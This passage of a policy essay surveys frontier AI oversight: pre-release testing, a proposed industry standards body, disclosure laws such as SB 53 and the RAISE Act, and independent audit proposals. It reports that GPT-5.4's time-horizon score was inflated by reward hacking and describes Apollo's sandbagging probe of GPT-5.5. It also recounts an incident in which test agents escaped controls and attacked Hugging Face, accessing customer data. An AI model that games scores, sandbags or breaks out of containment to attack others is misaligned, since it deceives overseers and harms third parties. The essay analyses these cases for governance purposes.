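
| Claim | Setup that could support it |
|---|---|
| The model can do this task | The strongest realistic harness, tools and budget |
| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with harnesses chosen in advance |
| The safeguards withstand this attacker | The strongest attack that this attacker could mount within a stated budget |

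METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, uses a fixed setup to compare models by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. When METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models so that readers wouldn't mistake a difference between tests for a difference between models.

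Even with the right setup, a score can be too high because the model saw the answers in training or exploited a loophole in the scoring (reward hacking). METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting them.

A score may also be too low, which is the more dangerous error when evaluators are looking for harmful abilities. The model may refuse the task, the task may be impossible because a file is missing, or the model may deliberately do badly (sandbagging). Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered nearly everything correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed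 moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. OpenAI argues that readers need both results, because the model's suspicion is a reason not to read too much into its correct answers.

The playbook recommends that an evaluation report state the claim, the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for these errors. This would be a large improvement on current practice, since the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored contained little information about evaluators' access and resources.

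OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models. Its playbook includes advice for evaluators on getting the best performance from the models and a request for at least one baseline run through Codex. This advice should generally raise capability scores, which a company would not want if it were only trying to make its models look safe. But a long list of requirements gives a developer more grounds to blame an unwelcome result on the setup. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions.

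### Proposals for a standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants tests like these to become a condition of release. In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, he called on the US to create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates US brokers and is supervised by a federal agency.

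Under this plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that agents deceive people or try to bypass their safeguards. It would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger seemed great enough. A required pass would amount to certification, and the AI Security Institute, when it described its own methods, considered the science "too nascent" for that.

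The idea quickly won support from Hassabis's rivals. *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for an agency with more public authority, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block unsafe models.

The government moved more slowly. On August 3 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it didn't release the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had also drafted an executive order to set up a public-private body, but that effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to Li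 Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). News outlets had not reported a launch by early December.

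The companies' plan differs from the essay in several ways:

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government role | Federal oversight | No government oversight |
| Who runs the tests | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Undecided; the body may only support outside testers |
| Result of failing | Eventually, no release in the US | Enforcement powers not set out |
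| Models covered | Any above a benchmark threshold, whether open or closed | Criteria undecided; Meta and many open-source developers probably left out at first |

The new body would also accredit independent auditors and set rules for reporting safety incidents. Its relationship with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models for the government, is unsettled. Li reports that some members of the companies' working group doubt CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to supplement its work.

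Others would rather strengthen CAISI itself. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would give it formal authority and $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Abroad, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called on September 22 for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

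### Who chooses the tests and the pass marks

The main objection is that developers would be judging their own models. They can leave out questions that would make their models look bad, or set the danger threshold just above their models' scores. Even in the GPT-5.5 exercise, which a government institute carried out, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. Hassabis also proposes that the standards body consult the labs on its first tests. Li reports that some people in the industry also worry that the largest companies could write standards that keep out competitors, especially open-source developers.

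Defenders of testing reply that developers have to be involved early because they know best how to get the most out of their models. The AI Security Institute asks for regular discussions with developers' staff. Hassabis's longer-term answer is for the standards body to write its own "held-out" tests, which the labs would never see and so couldn't train their models to pass. He also told Axios that he wants a majority of the board to be independent. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, welcomed the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, especially its inclusion of independent experts. He argued that governments and big technology companies shouldn't make these decisions alone, partly because the US government was considering taking a stake in AI companies.

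The reply is convincing about the tests, provided that someone builds the held-out ones, which Hassabis expects only "eventually". It is weaker about the pass marks, because a held-out test can measure how much a model knows about attacking hospitals but can't determine how much knowledge is too much. Setting that limit means judging what risks the public should bear, and the AI Security Institute argues that governments have a significant role in that judgement. The companies' September plan strengthens the objection because it leaves out the federal oversight that Hassabis had proposed.

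A pass mark also matters little if a company faces no consequences for missing it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed tests, and a requirement to fix what the testers find.

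Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Competitors would have good reason to look for faults that a developer might prefer to overlook. But they would also gain from delaying a rival's launch, so someone else would have to decide which faults were serious enough to stop the release.

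## The case for public disclosure

A government that wants to make safety tests compulsory has to decide which tests count and what result is a pass, and experts haven't agreed on either. People who put disclosure first think governments can act before these questions are settled. Developers would publish how they manage risks, what they tested and what they found, and would report serious accidents. Legislators could then use that record to decide whether they need stronger rules.

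### Why disclosure could come first

Supporters often start from what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may commit to rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

California built its policy around this problem. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies choose how to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, and others check it. One of its historical examples is tobacco, where companies knew much more about the dangers of their product than they told the public. Wiener then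 announced that he had expanded another bill, SB 53, along the lines the experts had recommended (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, 2025). The final law's opening findings include the sentence "Greater transparency can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust" (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should implement SB 53. According to the report, the law is valuable mainly for the evidence it should produce, and is "a critical first step." The report recommends that the state get better at evaluating models, receive more information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but the report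 calls for more oversight of such companies.

Public disclosure also has supporters who are wary of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A law written a few years ago might have required the question-and-answer tests that OpenAI now considers inadequate. A law that requires companies to publish whatever tests they ran would still apply when the tests change.

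Disclosure also takes fairly little extra work, at least for the largest developers, which were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards before any law required them. When several companies publish the same kind of document, outsiders can see which company promises less.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since endorsed the model that California and other states share. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the company sees it as the basis for a national standard and calls this "reverse federalism". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Support from the companies suggests that they find the rules tolerable, but it may also mean that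 the rules require little of them.

### What developers must disclose

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses third parties to assess risks, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.

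The company must also publish a report by the day it releases a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. An ordinary system card can serve as the report if it contains this information. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

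"Catastrophic risk" here covers only the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A company can therefore comply fully without publishing anything about discrimination or job losses.

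The law also lets each company decide the substance of its framework, including the danger thresholds and the tests. But a company that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Because a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one, the penalty gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

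New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It may differ most from California's law in its regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the Department of Financial Services receives broad powers to write and enforce rules, so it could make the disclosure duties more detailed without a new law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

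The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI relies less on the public. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, as published in July 2025, send their framework and a report on each of their most advanced models to the EU AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A separate transparency chapter has developers keep technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models.

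| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary guide to duties in force since August 2025, which the EU can enforce since August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | To the AI Office, sometimes with a public summary |
| Report on a new model | Public, by the day of release | Public | To the AI Office, sometimes with a public summary |
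| Serious incidents | To the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To the state within 72 hours | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### The hack that California's law didn't cover

The incident rules faced an early test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. About 700 of them spent roughly two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

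California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026) told in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
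- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth comes closest, but it applies only if the agents deceive the developer as well as escape its controls. So a developer can lose control of hundreds of agents that break into another company and not have to report it. The EU code has a lower threshold here, because it counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents even when nobody is hurt.

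Wiener told Pho that signing the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Even if the threshold had been lower, the law would not have made the hack public. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised, aggregated yearly summary. The public learned about the hack because OpenAI and Hugging Face each published an account. Incident reporting can help the state respond and show legislators which problems are common, but it shouldn't count as public disclosure.

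### Enforcement so far

No penalty under California's SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, and New York's law hasn't taken effect. But in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and the group said it hadn't done so, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Supporters expect disclosure to work this way, by letting outsiders notice when something a company publicly promised is missing. Outsiders can do only so much about it, because only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53.

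On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The claims that Xinhua describes rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. It seeks court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law.

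The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has yet tested this allegation. If it is true, outsiders who relied on OpenAI's publications knew of at most about a third of the incidents and could not have known how many were missing.

### How much developers disclose

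The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the broadest measure of public disclosure. It uses 100 indicators to score companies on what they disclose about how they build their models, how the models perform, and how people use them after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

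The fall is partly due to changes in the index. The 2025 edition used new indicators and covered several companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall doesn't prove that each company became more secretive. The index also gives credit for many disclosures that have little to do with catastrophic risks, such as information about training data. But IBM's score makes it hard to argue that a company can't disclose most of these things, though a frontier developer may have more secrets to protect.

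In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked much more closely at one kind of information. They compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the report met each criterion, and all three then settled any disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections.

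Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the combined comparison, but no single report came close to that. For their best-reported tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the reports met the other seven criteria. For example, none gave an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or named a result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

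The researchers chose these companies because they were already among the most open, so a typical developer probably disclosed less. The comparison is also more than a year old and covers neither red teaming nor uplift trials. SB 53 has since made reports compulsory, but it requires only summaries of the assessments and their results. A company could leave out most of what STREAM specifies and still comply.

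Missing details can change what a reader concludes. In the o3 report, both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59% on a test of virology knowledge, which suggests that the new model was no better. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators had both models pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

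Safety frameworks leave even more unspecified. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks. They adapted their 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

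A company that copied the best answer to every criterion from its competitors would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without inventing anything new. The gap between the best available answers and the median company is widest for governance, where the best answers add up to 75% and the median company scores 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audits. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, usually because it used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Many companies said only that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development.

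These scores depend on a demanding standard that SaferAI researchers helped to write, and on some subjective judgement. They also measure only what a company has put in writing, and it may do more or less than that. Still, readers who can't tell what a framework commits a company to can't tell whether the company met those commitments. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to companies working out how to manage risks than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

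Publication nevertheless made the comparison possible. The study found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and nobody outside those companies could have known this without publication. SB 53 now requires large developers to justify such changes publicly, so the next comparison may show whether the requirement makes a difference.

### Selective reports, secrets and readers

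A developer that writes its own report can choose what to include. Staufer and colleagues warn that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if the company reports it selectively, and companies have strong incentives to look good. Practice can also vary within one company, as four Google DeepMind documents averaged between 0.56 and 1.44 on Staufer and colleagues' scale from 0 to 2.

Supporters reply that reporting standards make omissions easier to see. STREAM is a checklist for a particular kind of test. The "audit cards" that Staufer and colleagues propose cover the circumstances of any evaluation, including who did it, what access they had, who paid them and whether anyone reviewed the work. If a report doesn't say whether the safeguards were on during a test, a reader knows not to rely on the score. But a checklist can't reveal a test that the company ran and never mentioned. SB 53's ban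 on misleading statements might cover some of these cases, although it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The most useful details are sometimes the most dangerous to publish. Test questions about weapons could help an attacker, and they could spoil the test if they end up in a later model's training data. An exact description of a filter could show people how to get round it. SB 53 therefore lets companies redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. STREAM suggests that a company can publish one example question, with parts removed if necessary, and have a third party confirm that other sensitive details exist.

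Confidential reports to regulators, which the EU code mostly depends on, can include details that would be unsafe to publish. But outside researchers can't use them to compare companies or find mistakes, which was part of the original case for disclosure. The reports also work only if the regulator has people who understand them. New York plans to charge large developers to pay for its new oversight office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In California, the reports go to an agency that mainly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes.

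Critics also doubt that anyone can make sense of what companies publish. Few members of the public will read a long system card or know whether 59% on a virology test is alarming. Supporters reply that they don't have to, because specialists can read the reports and explain them, as Reed and colleagues did by reporting the experts' scores alongside Gemini's. Journalists, investors and rival companies may also notice things. This answer is persuasive if the reports contain enough information for specialists to work with, but the STREAM comparison suggests they often don't.

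Employees can supply some of the missing information, since they may know about a test or an accident that the company left out. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or the appropriate people within the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

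California's AI law protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified. Other employees can still rely on the state's general whistleblower rules if they report a violation of the law, but those rules may not help them if they report a danger that breaks no law. Such dangers are likely when the AI law leaves most safety decisions to the company. The AI law also does not protect employees who report to journalists. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState. Illinois, the third state to pass such a law, also requires large developers to undergo independent audits, because disclosure alone gives outsiders no way to confirm what a company tells them.

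## The case for independent audits

People who prioritize audits want qualified outsiders to check a company's claims about its safety work against its internal records. An auditor with access to OpenAI's incident records, for example, could have counted the incidents that California alleges the company never disclosed.

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case. They want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to examine every frontier developer, while governments set minimum rules and supervise the auditors. They doubt that governments could hire enough specialists to do this themselves, and they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. Several contributors to the proposal work at organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. These contributors know from experience how little outsiders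 get to see, but their employers would also gain from demand for audits.

### Why look inside the company

Companies have good reasons to keep much of the relevant information secret, and disclosure laws allow for this, so outsiders can't rely on publication alone. Companies in other industries routinely show financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers information they would never publish. An AI auditor could likewise read an unredacted safety report and tell the public whether the redactions were justified.

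Developers also judge their own work while racing to release it, which can lead even honest staff to miss or play down problems. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves. They also describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a model early to meet a launch date. An outside auditor has less reason to stay quiet or rush the checks. Someone who audits several companies may also notice that one lacks a protection the others consider routine.

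Independent audits could also benefit careful developers. Any company can claim that its model is safe, and most customers and insurers can't verify this. A company that spends heavily on safety may therefore gain no advantage over a competitor that only says it does. A credible audit would let customers and insurers distinguish between the two companies.

The last argument is that risk arises from the whole organisation and not only from a model. An inspector can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". They describe four ways it can happen:

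- The auditor examines the main product, while the company also runs research models or special versions for customers with fewer protections.
- The company changes a setting after the audit, for example by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat still does harm as part of an agent.
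- The public service is secure but the storage of the model's weights is not, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

Recent incidents support this argument. Anthropic's filters were missing on platforms for contractors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test inside OpenAI. Someone who examined only the companies' public products would have missed both problems. Auditors would therefore look at governance and computing hardware as well as models. A large, unexplained use of chips may mean that a company is training a model it hasn't mentioned.

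### How an audit would run

Brundage and colleagues wrote that full audits of this kind did not yet exist, so the process they describe is a proposal, drawn largely from other industries. Suppose, for example, that a developer claims it never uses a new model, even internally, until the model has passed a test for biological weapons risks.

The auditor and the company would first sign a contract that sets the scope. The auditor would list the claims to verify and the standards to apply, which could come from the company's safety framework, the law or industry practice. Ideally, the auditor would also write down in advance what evidence would confirm each claim, because this makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The scope could still grow if a problem emerged during the audit.

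The auditor would then check the records to compare the date of each test with the date staff began using the model. In minutes and decision logs, the auditor might find that a manager had approved an exception. Interviews would help the auditor learn whether people follow the written procedure. An engineer might explain, for example, that teams in a hurry call a new model a "small update" and skip the test.

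The auditor would also test the models, with and without safeguards, and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. These tests are useful only if the auditor receives the same model that customers or employees use, so the auditor would have to check that too. The company would promise not to keep the auditor's questions or train on them. It could protect its secrets by making auditors work on its premises or by letting only a few of them see the most sensitive material. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

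Before the findings became final, the company could correct factual errors and supply evidence that the auditor had missed. The auditor would control the conclusions and record the company's objections, and an arbitrator could settle remaining disputes. The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary of the scope, the conclusions and the auditor's degree of confidence, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

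An audit result would be valid only while the facts it relied on stayed the same. The report would list those facts, such as the model version and filter settings, and a significant change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. Auditors might examine governance once or twice a year, review each major release or serious accident separately, and use software to monitor the settings continuously. But there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new review. Reviewing every small update would give auditors more work than they could finish, while reviewing only a few would leave certificates in force for systems that had become quite different.

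### What the auditor takes on trust

An auditor with only three weeks and a few documents has to believe much of what the company says. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much to rely on an audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as forecast in January 2026 |
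|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Most of what the company says | Feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
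| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, processes and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

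An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful, but the auditor couldn't rule out that the company had a second system it never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They concede that work at this level wouldn't count as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

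At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can catch carelessness, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they sample. They would probably have found Anthropic's missing filters if their sample had included the contractor platforms, and missed them otherwise. An AAL-1 auditor who looked only at the public chatbot would almost certainly have missed them. At AAL-3, all of a company's activities are in scope by default, including contractor platforms.

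The highest level is for people who think the company would cheat if it could. It borrows methods used to verify arms control treaties. Inspectors might arrive unannounced, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the US and China may eventually need such audits to verify that both are keeping to a safety agreement.

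They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 is the only level with existing examples. Their forecast implies that AAL-2 should be possible by now if there has been investment in standard methods and in ways of protecting secrets, but it doesn't show that anyone has completed such an audit. Their forecasts were much less certain for the two levels meant to expose deliberate deception, so for now the public can learn more from an audit about a company's carelessness than about its dishonesty.

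### The industry's narrower version

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, asks for much less. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members use outside assessors "where appropriate" to complement their internal work. The developer decides when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look.

Assessors can do three kinds of work under this approach. They can confirm the developer's results, for example by repeating a test in which a model fell just below a danger threshold. They can test the model with their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards. They can also supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The first kind overlaps with auditing, since an assessor may examine the developer's whole argument from test results to the release decision. But the Forum does not cover broader auditing practices, and it focuses more on models and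 their safeguards than on how the company is run.

There is a reasonable case for this restraint. Internal teams know their systems best, few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and results from different assessors are hard to compare without technical standards. If a model is far from any danger threshold, a light check may be enough, and the few qualified experts can spend their time on riskier models.

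However, an auditor would want to check how close a model is to a danger threshold. A company that underestimates its model's capabilities will also underestimate its need for outside help. The Forum acknowledges that experts who only add to a developer's capacity do less to evaluate its safety claims. A company could therefore truthfully say that third parties took part in its testing even if none of them checked its conclusions.

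### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require outside checks of the largest AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill grew out of the draft Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

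The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out two separate checks, and the very largest developers would have to undergo both:

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered, by totals over three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
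| Question | Does the company substantially follow its own published safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's safeguards good enough? |
| Who does it | A competent third party that the developer hires | An organisation that the developer hires and the Department of Commerce has licensed |
| Frequency | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days | The government and the developer at the same time |

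Policy Gradients, published by the technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising legislative proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks. It supports the bill's division of labour because Congress wouldn't have to write technical standards into law. The licensed verifiers would propose their own tests and methods, and the government would approve them.

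For the compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial stake in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the findings. The developer would have to provide all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, but it could forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes. The lead auditor would have to sign the report.

A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved not safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had not made the repairs it recommended. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, although the developer would still choose which one to hire. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could temporarily suspend the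 model, including the developer's internal use of it. Developers that broke the audit and verification rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation. California's disclosure law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, with no daily rate.

Accountants have had longer than AI auditors to learn what makes an audit work. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. An auditor who arrives a year after a release depends on what people wrote down when they made the decision, so a right of access may not help much if the company kept poor records.

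Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers at a meeting in Washington that the company supports parts of the bill, including the audit requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, published on September 15, reports that OpenAI had never before backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. This support goes well beyond the Forum's position that developers should decide when outside assessment is appropriate. But supporting parts of the bill doesn't commit OpenAI to the rest, such as the government's power to suspend a model.

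The FRONTIER Act is not law. It went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further step as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. No vote on the act appears to have been made public by early December.

### State laws

Three states acted in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of these measures.

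Illinois went furthest by requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. California passed two laws that prepare for audits without requiring any. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state commission to study how to license auditors and to recommend legislation, which lawmakers may consider in early 2027.

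Illinois therefore has an audit mandate, while California is still working out who should be allowed to audit and how. The FRONTIER Act may undo some of this, because it would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers for catastrophic risks. Trahan's summary of the bill lists the Illinois law as a target. California's register might survive because it regulates auditors rather than developers.

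### Lessons from finance and aviation

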